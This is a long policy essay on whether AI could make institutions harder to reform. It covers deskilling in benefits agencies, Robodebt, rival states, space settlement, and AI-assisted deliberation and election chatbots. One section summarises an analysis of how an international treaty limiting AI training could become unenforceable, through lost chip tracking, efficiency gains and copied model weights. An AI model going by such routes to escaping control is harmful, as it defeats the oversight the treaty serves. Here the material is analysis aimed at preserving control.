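There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, at least over short periods, but only weak evidence that experienced professionals forget what they already know. Over decades, reduced learning matters more than forgetting, because experienced people retire. If the benefits agency stopped hiring caseworkers, it could eventually lose all of them, even if none had forgotten how to do the job.

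### When the work gets done but nobody can explain it

A test of skill would miss some losses. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, uses the term *capacity dissolution* for cases where good results continue but people can no longer explain, challenge or repair the practice that produces them. An applicant might get a clear and legally correct letter from the benefits agency but be unable to reach anyone who could explain why the rule behind it was written that way.

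Yao lists five capacities that people need to keep: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a system, and taking part in the shared work through which they learn the other four. Even if a few specialists keep their skills, a legal right to appeal achieves little when hardly anyone has learned to judge the rule. The loss of these capacities can look like progress at first. An agency's policy memos may improve, for example, and the agency may not notice that a well-written memo is no longer evidence that its author understood the alternatives. Yao makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how common the problem is.

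*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests why governments might let themselves lose the ability to change systems they rely on. Policy myopia means dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Each crisis takes staff and money from long-term work, so officials hand more decisions to AI and get less practice at questioning it. Sahoo simulates this by assuming that human capacity shrinks by up to 8 percent a year through delegation and another 9 percent when nobody uses it. In the simulation, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, but other assumed rates produce results from 8 to 50 years.

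The mechanism is plausible, but the dates deserve little weight. Sahoo took the simulation's rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing and forgetting. In the central equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, so the simulation could hardly have shown a government rebuilding it. The paper's only real data, on the US budget, are also inconsistent. Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and at about 86 percent of all federal spending, which would make the whole budget about $174 billion, when it was actually well over $2 trillion.

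### Interruption and speed

A government with enough skilled people might still not dare to switch systems. If the benefits agency pays 2 million households $1,000 a month, a month-long failure would leave them $2 billion short. The danger grows as other services start using the agency's records. If ten services depend on those records, and each has a 95 percent chance of continuing to work smoothly through a change, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. A minister would also be blamed for a stoppage, but not for a flaw inherited from earlier governments.

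Governments can still interrupt the most advanced AI. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. A foreign benefits agency that relied on one of those models would have had almost no time to find a replacement.

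Losing access to an AI system need not be a disaster if people still know how to work without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in Italian programmers' output when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that the ban was short and that some programmers may have bypassed it. ChatGPT had also been available to them for only a few months.

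Slow correction is a problem even if switching is easy. Suppose an update causes the agency's AI to wrongly reject 4 percent of claims, and a court takes 18 months to rule against it. By then, 180,000 claimants have lost money. If the supplier updates the system every three months, the ruling will also be about a version the agency stopped using long ago. The court could order the agency to turn the AI off sooner, but that would interrupt everyone's payments.

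Even simple automation can harm many people before the courts correct it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and told people they owed money. Staff had previously checked such mismatches by hand, which limited how many people a mistake could affect. The government did not concede in court that the method was unlawful until November 2019, after it had pursued more than 400,000 people. It later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars, but for many people the correction came years late.

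*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues from a formal model that new governments can exploit administrative reforms their predecessors made for AI, and that expanded use of AI may be hard to reverse.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI itself?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether a government could still act if it decided that AI development had become too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on advanced AI. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gathers all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would undermine the limit. He lists 15 ways such an agreement could stop being feasible and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

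| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | People defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spreads across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI, or longer running times, get round the limit |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run by itself |
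| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society depends on AI or wants more of it; power spreads to more countries, or war breaks out | |

Few factories make advanced chips, so governments can track new ones fairly easily, but smuggled or secretly stockpiled chips are harder to find. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, about 400 would be enough in five years at the lower rate, and fewer than 30 in two years at the higher one.

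Once somebody has trained such a model, a few chips may be enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even an honest government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. These problems also make each other worse. For example, training spread across small sites is more dangerous if governments have already lost track of many chips.

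The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and his paper contains no new data, but they show an important difference between dependence and the other dangers. He rates dependence as difficult to reverse, whereas everything in the last column involves knowledge or files that people can copy. A country can become less dependent on AI by training new caseworkers, but it can't remove every copy of an algorithm or the knowledge of how it works. Barnett would also let people keep using existing AI that is not dangerous, so hospitals and benefits agencies would not have to switch anything off.

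Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, he recommends acting early by tracking computer chips, developing ways to monitor them, requiring AI companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. This is sensible if the risks are as large as he thinks, but a worldwide system for monitoring computers would also give whoever runs it power that later generations might struggle to take back.

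### Why dependence may be less of a trap

Societies already depend on systems that very few people could explain, such as bank payments and power grids, yet countries have changed both. Yao accepts that no society can expect everyone to master everything, and asks only that enough understanding survive among specialists, officials and the people affected. This is a good answer to the worry that most people don't understand the systems they rely on, but it is less convincing for a system that no living person has ever run, or one that only its supplier understands.

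AI could also make old systems much cheaper to replace. It could read the benefits agency's software and millions of past decisions, write down the rules they follow, build a new system and test it on old claims. Governments have often kept outdated software for decades because this work was slow and expensive. AI could help train people too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial in which unrestricted AI left high-school students worse at mathematics when working alone, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm.

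This would probably help a government switch AI systems more than it would help it return to human decision-making. Someone would still have to check the replacement, and if the same model wrote both the replacement and its tests, it might make the same mistake in each.

Another reply is that society will not change as fast as AI does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think this transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations change. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention. If so, governments have time to build alternatives before they come to depend on AI. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability, though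 they also want serious reforms. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The view that institutions will adopt AI slowly suggests that societies will not quickly become dependent on it, but not that they could easily stop using it. The habits, contracts and regulations that make an agency take ten years to adopt AI could also make it take ten years to give it up. Even if an agency takes years to install an AI system, a mistake by that system can then reach every claimant in a day.

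### Keeping the ability to switch

The benefits agency could keep the option of returning to human decisions fairly cheaply. If human caseworkers decided a random 5 percent of claims without seeing the AI's answer, 300 people would handle 150,000 claims a year at a cost of $24 million. If a government wanted to switch back, those 300 could build up a workforce of 1,800 in one year and 10,800 in two. In the meantime, the agency could use their decisions to measure how often the AI was wrong, test a change of policy, or settle disagreements between two suppliers' systems. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, similarly describes restoring the lost practice as, in principle, the most straightforward remedy for deskilling.

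Practice drills would help reveal losses that nobody had noticed. The agency could turn off the AI in one region for a week each year, with extra staff on hand. For work that people and AI do together, it could choose tools that give hints before answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) suggests that this may preserve learning, but that it is harder to make people better than they would have been without AI.

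To avoid being stuck with one supplier, the agency should own its records in a format that others can read and have a second company process some of the claims. Appeals should go to people, or at least to a system that a different company built. An expiry date on the contract would help only if a replacement were ready.

Fast updates also need limits. The agency could try each update on 1 percent of claims and keep the previous version ready to run. A court that had doubts about an update could then suspend it at once, and payments would continue under the previous version.

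All this costs money every year and seems wasteful until somebody needs it, so Sahoo wants constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work. A finance minister could save $24 million by cutting the 300 caseworkers, and claimants might notice no difference until a later government tried to change the system.

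## Would rival states and the chance to leave still force change?

Governments often put off expensive reforms until other countries make the delay dangerous or embarrassing. A stronger state may threaten to conquer them, officials may notice that a neighbour is doing better, and citizens may move there. This pressure can work even when people at home have little power, so it would matter more if AI weakened voters, strikers and rebels, though AI could also end the pressure itself.

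### How foreigners have forced reform

Japan's rulers had shut out most foreigners for two centuries and had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. In July 1853 four American warships arrived near the capital, and their commander, Matthew Perry, demanded that Japan open its ports. The government could not fight them off, so it signed a treaty the next year and began to rearm. Its opponents at home overthrew it in 1868. The new leaders went much further, abolishing the feudal domains and the samurai's privileges, making schooling compulsory, sending senior ministers abroad to study foreign institutions, and setting up an elected parliament by 1890. They made these reforms without Japan having been conquered, because they had seen what European navies did to China.

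Military pressure rewards changes that make a state stronger, but those changes may not make it fairer. In Japan, for example, only about 1 percent of people could vote in 1890, and the country later used its modern army to take over Korea.

The Soviet Union had too many nuclear weapons for anyone to invade it, but its leaders still felt pressure from comparison with richer countries. Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, argues that Communist Party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's first president, wrote that a visit to a Texas supermarket in 1989 filled him with despair for the Soviet people. It is hard to know how much such comparisons mattered, since the price of Soviet oil had also collapsed and the war in Afghanistan had gone badly. They also affect only rulers who see the difference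 and mind it. North Korea's rulers have lived beside a much richer South Korea for decades and changed little.

Ordinary people can act on the same comparison by leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Exit deprives a government of workers and taxpayers, but it can also remove the people most likely to complain. Suppose 550 of a country's 1,000 voters want a reform. If the 150 who want it most emigrate, only 400 of the remaining 850 support it, so it fails.

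In East Germany, emigration eventually helped protest at home. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way. Others protested at home, chanting that they were staying, and the Wall opened in November. Hirschman had expected exit to weaken voice, but he concluded that the two had reinforced each other in East Germany.

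East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it needed its workers. A government with AI to do the work would lose little when people left, and might be glad to see its critics go. Richer countries might also be less willing to accept emigrants if they no longer needed workers either. Emigration could therefore put much less pressure on governments to reform, even if people were still free to leave.

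### A world with no rivals

A world government would have no foreign rivals to fear or copy, and its citizens would have nowhere else to go. William MacAskill thinks one could arise without anybody planning it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might soon control nearly all the useful labour in the world. The governing board of the project that built it would decide whom the AI obeyed, and could turn into something like a world government. He worries about this even if the leading country is a democracy, because it could become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight.

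The leading country might outgrow its rivals without fighting them if it claimed the solar system's resources first. The sun gives off at least a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

Past empires without serious rivals did not last, although none of them covered the world. The Mongol empire broke into separate states within about sixty years, and several Chinese dynasties with no equal nearby fell to rebellions. A permanent world government would have to stop its own provinces and armies from becoming new rivals. Earlier emperors never managed this for long, but loyal AI soldiers and officials might make it possible.

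A world government could also keep some competition going inside its borders. In 1869 the American territory of Wyoming, where men outnumbered women by about six to one, gave women the vote, partly to attract settlers. Other western states followed, and by the time the whole country did in 1920, voters had decades of evidence that women's suffrage was harmless. A world federation could get similar benefits if its members set their own laws and people could move between them. But the central government would have to permanently respect those freedoms, and there would be no outside power to object if it didn't.

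### When attack stops paying

Rivals could also survive but lose the ability to threaten each other. This could happen under *defence-dominance*, where holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. In his earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that the division of territory between states could then become permanent without anyone ruling the world, and a cruel regime could last indefinitely beside a successful one.

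Suppose attackers have to outspend a defender three to one to win. A regime with just over a quarter of the world's resources would be safe even if everyone else united against it. At 99 to one, it would need only a little over 1 percent. But a fixed advantage cannot protect a regime forever if its economy keeps growing more slowly than the rest of the world's. If its economy grew by 1 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent, its share would fall from a quarter to 1 percent in about 180 years. To be safe forever, a badly run country would also have to stop falling behind, perhaps because growth had ended everywhere or because AI made all regimes equally productive.

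Defensive advantages have so far been temporary. Castles protected their owners until gunners could knock down the walls, and trenches held on the Western Front until armies got past them with tanks and new tactics. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on a system to intercept nuclear missiles but never got a reliable one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses this failure to argue that some weapons are very hard to defend against, and says that AI often helps attackers too. Many viruses have no cure, and operators of power grids and other critical systems may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt service.

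A permanent defensive advantage would have to cover engineered diseases and cyberattacks as well as invasions, and it would have to withstand every later invention. Even then, it would end only military pressure from abroad, like the pressure Perry's warships put on Japan. The Soviet Union was already nearly impossible to conquer when its leaders lost confidence in their system. To avoid pressure to change, a well-defended regime would also have to keep its people from leaving and its officials from learning, or caring, how people lived elsewhere.

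### When there is nothing left to invent

New technology has often upset old orders without foreign involvement. *AGI and Lock-in* cites farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity, when all the important inventions exist, rulers would no longer face surprises like these.

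People have thought they were close to the end of discovery before. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great principles of physics seemed firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and relativity and quantum theory came soon after. Goldstein and Salib cite research on whether good ideas are getting harder to find, but also Michael Nielsen's argument that finding a field's basic laws may be only the beginning. Computer scientists, for example, worked out what computation was in the 1930s and have been finding new uses for it since.

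A ruler who wanted to avoid surprises could ban new technology without waiting for technology to mature. Japan's rulers did something similar with guns, and it worked until foreigners arrived with much better ones. A ban is therefore safe only if everyone follows it, which probably requires a world government or a very strong treaty.

Arguments could still upset people after invention stopped. The British campaign against the slave trade relied on pamphlets, petitions and witnesses, none of which was new in the 1780s. Technological maturity would make existing political orders more secure, but it would not by itself stop people from noticing when those orders are unjust.

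### Who gets the stars?

Space settlement is the hardest case for the view that rivalry will keep forcing states to reform. In an essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a fairer way of allocating them might still rest on a moral mistake.

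The evidence on defence is theoretical and comes from physics. Wiblin, explaining an AI researcher's analysis, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years apart. A laser fired from Andromeda would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim it would be 5 million years old by then. It could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but would almost always miss settlements that kept changing course. Projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they would give the defenders up to about 250,000 years' warning. The defenders could then make them miss with a small push from a laser. Invading ships would have to slow down, which would make them very easy to see.

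The defender's advantages grow with distance and are much smaller between neighbouring stars. The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light years away, so attackers there would have information only about eight and a half years old, and their projectiles would give less than six months' warning. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that technology now favours attackers in the space around Earth. The case for permanent borders is therefore much stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars. A group could also win control of the whole solar system before anyone left it, and then there might be no rivals to divide the stars.

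A defender that could hit back would not need perfect protection. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) assumes that any defence can fail, but notes that some space habitats or colony ships might survive a first strike. An attacker would have to worry about the survivors. The paper also notes that across interstellar distances, nobody can check whether another civilisation is telling the truth without going there, which would make peace treaties hard to trust.

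International law leaves largely open who should own resources in space. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), countries cannot claim sovereignty there, but the United States, Luxembourg, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let private parties extract resources for profit. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers". He suggests that new space laws could make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which might be easy to add now because hardly anyone thinks it matters.

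### Trade between owners who need nothing

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that a land grab in space could leave control in very few hands. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners of a resource rarely stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and if they hoard it, inventors look for substitutes. Goldstein and Salib would accept property rights for first arrivals, because common ownership weakens the incentive to develop space, and dividing it into tiny shares makes deals too hard to arrange.

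John D. Rockefeller needed workers and customers, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order breaking up his company, Standard Oil. The owner of a star system might need neither workers nor customers, because AI could make everything he wanted, and he might not be subject to any court.

Two owners of stars might have nothing to trade. Suppose there are 100 identical stars, one owner has 90 and the other has 10, and each wants to fill as much of space as possible with its own favourite thing. If each extra star is worth as much to its owner as the first, any transfer makes one side better off only by making the other worse off. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* makes this point about groups that value resources this way.

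Goldstein and Salib answer that owners can still gain from specialising and from inventing better ways to use what they have. In the example, the smaller owner might discover how to get 20 percent more out of every star. The larger owner would gain by trading fewer than 15 stars for the method, since 75 stars would then produce as much as 90 did before. The division could move from 90–10 to nearly 75–25. But if the larger owner made the discovery, it could charge the smaller one more than a star and a half, making the division more unequal. The larger owner would probably make most of the discoveries, since it would have nine times the resources for research.

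This reply is good as long as there are discoveries to sell. At technological maturity there would be none left, and if both owners had the same AI and designs, they would gain little from specialising.

Owners of different star systems might still make deals about how to use them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which people each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something they all care about. If everyone agrees to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as they could produce alone, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. Such a deal could improve life in many star systems, but it would not change who owned them. It also requires owners who share some values and can trust each other. Owners could also threaten to create things that others hate unless those others hand over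 resources.

Trade between owners also cannot replace reform by the people who live under them. If a ruler sold a star system at a fair price, its inhabitants would get a new ruler they had not chosen. They could emigrate only if the new ruler let them go and someone else took them in, and by then every reachable star might have an owner. *Engineering Territory* describes Silicon Valley projects to escape existing states by founding communities at sea, online or in space. Such projects might let the founders leave their states, but their descendants would also need a way to leave the new communities.

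Goldstein and Salib imagine a better arrangement in which large regions of space agree on basic constitutional rules and trade under them. Their argument is much stronger if settlers leave under laws that somebody can enforce where they settle, including a right to emigrate. Those laws would have to be in place before the settlers had their own weapons and industry.

### The price of keeping rivals

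Rivalry between states keeps some reforms possible, but it can also lead to war, even when defenders have the advantage. Before the First World War, better guns had made attacking harder, but most military leaders still believed that attackers could win through morale and speed. As a result, according to *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022), each great power feared that an ally left to fight alone would quickly lose, so it bound itself more tightly to its allies and took on their quarrels. A war fought with advanced AI or engineered diseases could leave nobody to carry out reforms.

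Rivalry also makes each country reluctant to slow down. Suppose the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly, and each gains 3 points a year if both comply but only 1 if both race. A country that secretly races gains 5 in the first year, but then its rival finds out and both race. Over three years, cheating brings 7 points and keeping the agreement brings 9, so both have a reason to keep it. But if a one-year lead would let the cheater dominate the world, the prospect of losses in later years would no longer deter it. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill is fairly hopeful that spies would discover cheating quickly and that leaders on both sides would dislike very rapid change. But according to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI researcher known as Davidad thinks deals to slow the most advanced AI are no longer feasible, though the two countries could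 still agree to restrict its misuse.

Competition can also push everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi discusses how rivalry between digital minds, or a rush to settle space, might produce a future that no one deliberately chose. States that cannot safely stop competing are not free to reform whatever makes them competitive.

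Most of the danger comes from states' ability to conquer or overtake each other, but reform does not always depend on that ability. Japan's leaders changed course because they feared foreign navies, while East Germany came under pressure because many of its people watched West German television and left when a gap opened in the border. A world of well-defended states could keep this gentler pressure if it protected people's rights to leave and to hear foreign news, but the rulers with the most to lose from those rights would have to agree to them.

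## Could AI make reform easier?

People can learn from open borders and foreign news that others live better, but they still have to work out what has gone wrong at home and agree on what to do about it. Both take a lot of knowledge and time. AI could supply much of the knowledge and save much of the time, so it might help reformers as well as rulers.

Goldstein and Salib think democracy's ability to correct mistakes will be worth more in the far future than it is now. They expect governments to face a wider range of possible futures, and so to know less about which policies will work. Bad policies could also last much longer where nobody can vote rulers out, for instance under a dictator with a very long life. In a democracy, voters would still only have to notice that things were going badly.

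Goldstein and Salib admit that another traditional argument for democracy, that majorities judge better than individuals, may weaken. If 101 voters each have a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two policies, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. That is better than an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, but worse than an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. The case for error correction still holds, because somebody must be able to dismiss a government that ignores good advice or uses it for bad ends.

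Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real pressures on wages and predicted a crisis. Democracies instead built welfare states, and wages rose far above their level in his time. Nobody could have planned details such as a coal miner's descendants becoming ultrasound technicians. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that societies will not react. But the workers who won those reforms could strike, and several industrial democracies, including Germany and Italy, collapsed during that period.

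AI could also make elections more valuable without making them any harder to abolish. Suppose a bad policy lasts 20 years under a dictatorship and four under a democracy, so elections prevent 16 years of it. If AI let the dictator keep the policy for 1,000 years, elections would prevent 996. But the reward for abolishing elections would also grow, from 20 years in power to 1,000, and the same AI might make it easier to abolish them.

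### Finding out what has gone wrong

Governments often have evidence of their own failures in records that nobody has time to read. AI can read these records, but officials may not act on what it finds. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a system for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that some of the firms it flagged did not exist. But the tax department had no clear process for acting on these warnings, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

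Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem without any AI. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging people's income would not be lawful. An AI that spotted the flaw would have repeated advice that officials already had. It might have done more good if a welfare charity had used it and had access to the records.

### What chatbots tell voters

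Voters can use AI to check up on politicians for themselves. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, gave an AI system an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates suited him best, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Few voters would watch the whole video, so even a rough summary could leave them better informed.

Chatbots are less reliable when explaining how to vote. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six free chatbots about voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 29 percent of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time. The worst, Meta's Muse Spark, did so 61 percent of the time and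 twice got the date of the election wrong. Across all six models, accuracy fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish.

The chatbots did much better when a question contained a false claim about election fraud or a similar controversy. All six usually corrected it, and none endorsed such claims more than 4 percent of the time. The overall error rates may also be higher than the national average, because the researchers chose several states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

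In a later test of seven chatbots, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the website.

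These errors should be fairly easy to fix, because the right answers are on official websites. OpenAI planned to start showing voting information from Democracy Works, a specialist organisation, in autumn 2026, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. Until such fixes work, an adviser that is right nine times out of ten may help voters learn about candidates but be too unreliable for looking up a registration deadline, because a voter who misses the deadline may lose the chance to correct anything at that election.

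### Helping people find common ground

Even well-informed voters have to agree on an alternative. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

People in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system counted these predicted rankings as votes. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. Each question took about 15 minutes.

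Suppose two members want to lower the voting age, two want to leave it alone, and one wants to try the change in local elections first. The other four each rank their own side's statement first and the local trial second. The trial then beats either other statement by three votes to two, although it is only one person's favourite.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, but the AI produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterward. In a follow-up discussion, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views proportionately, but its revisions tended to give minority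 views too much weight.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the objection that a machine built to produce consensus may work against genuine deliberation. This could hinder reform if people agree on a statement because it requires nothing difficult of anyone. Supporters and opponents of Prohibition could probably have agreed that drunkenness was bad and crime was rising, but the country would still have had to decide whether to repeal the ban.

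More recent work uses AI to prepare people to argue with each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

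The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups' and 0.27 higher than the writing groups'. The average chatbot group did better than roughly 62 percent of the video groups. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed, which is where it would be most useful. But the same AI model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions. Checks by people and by another model supported the scores, but participants may still have picked up a style of argument that the model scores highly.

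Software can also replace the person who chairs a discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that manages the agenda and the queue of speakers, and privately encourages quiet people to talk. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a randomised trial in Finland, people's opinions shifted by similar amounts whether they met with a human moderator, in person or on video, or used the platform without one. A trial in Nepal produced mostly similar results.

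Moderators are no longer the main limit on how many people can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a legislature considered 50 important bills a year and each needed two hours of discussion, taking part in all of them would take each citizen 100 hours a year. Governments that want thoughtful public advice will probably still have to ask a small sample of people.

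### Two governments that tried it

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry used the Stanford platform to ask citizens how to deal with deepfakes and other false information. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers and selected 447 people, who met in groups of about ten. AI only helped to run the discussion. According to Tang, more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the resulting package. Tang says the legislature, where no party had a majority, passed one related law in May and another in July. Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

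This is the most encouraging case so far, but the account comes from the minister responsible, and nobody knows what would have happened without the assembly. The participants were also not quite a cross-section of the public, since 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields, according to Participedia. More importantly, hardly anyone in Taiwan wanted to defend fraudulent advertisements. Two broader proposals to regulate digital services, in 2018 and 2022, never reached debate in the legislature, according to IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI*.

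California has consulted more people but has produced fewer results so far. Its programme, Engaged California, first asked residents about recovery from the Los Angeles fires, then collected more than 2,500 ideas from over 1,450 state employees, according to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The state's data office used AI to sort the employees' ideas into categories that human researchers had drawn up. In May 2026 the programme invited every Californian to comment on AI policy.

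Participants most strongly supported safety rules, making AI companies answer for any damage they do, and shielding residents and nature from the effects of AI's heavy use of resources. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says their recommendations "will help guide policy decisions", but this does not oblige anyone to adopt them. A California bill, AB 2103, proposed that the programme's annual report should include what had happened to the previous year's recommendations, which would at least make them harder to ignore quietly.

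### Writing laws and making deals

AI can already draft simple laws. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. More ambitious uses are still mostly proposals. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) lists thirteen ways AI could help citizens take part in politics, including shaping bills and evaluating policies, but says the potential "remains largely unrealized".

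AI could lower the cost of drafting legislation, which would help most when a reform has public support but its supporters lack legal expertise. Lawyers filled this gap during the repeal of Prohibition by writing a model bill for the conventions that repealed it. With AI, a small campaign group could draft a version of its bill for every state and check each against that state's law, though a lawyer should still review the results.

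AI might also make it cheaper for large numbers of people to reach an agreement. Suppose smoke from a factory costs each of 1,000 neighbours $100 a year, or $100,000 in total, and a filter would cost $60,000 a year. The filter is worth buying. But if negotiating and enforcing an agreement costs each neighbour $50, the total comes to $110,000, which is more than the damage, so they give up. If AI cut that cost to $5 each, the total would be $65,000 and an agreement would make sense.

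Goldstein and Salib draw on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs nothing. They expect AI to bring people closer to that outcome by making it cheaper to check facts, detect fraud and enforce contracts. The argument is theoretical. If neighbours bargain with a factory to stop it polluting, the deal leaves its right to pollute in place, so they have to pay its owner to stop. Even with cheaper negotiation, each neighbour would still be better off letting the others pay.

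### When somebody can block the reform

Americans have had plenty of information about the Electoral College, the system in which states' electors choose the president, and for decades most have wanted to replace it with a national popular vote. Gallup found 80 percent in favour in 1968 and 58 percent in 2024, although support dipped just below half in 2016. The House of Representatives passed an amendment in 1969 by 338 votes to 70. In the Senate, opponents from the South and small states kept the debate going to prevent a vote. A motion to end the debate in September 1970 got a majority, 54 to 36, but fell six votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The Senate finally voted on a similar amendment in 1979, and the result, 51 to 48 in favour, was again short of two-thirds.

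Better information would probably not have changed these results. The senators understood the system well, and many opposed the amendment because they thought it would reduce their states' influence. Any 13 states can also block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have only about 4 percent of the population. Today the division is mainly between the parties. Republicans won the presidency in 2000 and 2016 with fewer votes than their opponents, and they support the change much less than Democrats do. The veto can block a change whether or not the majority is right about its merits.

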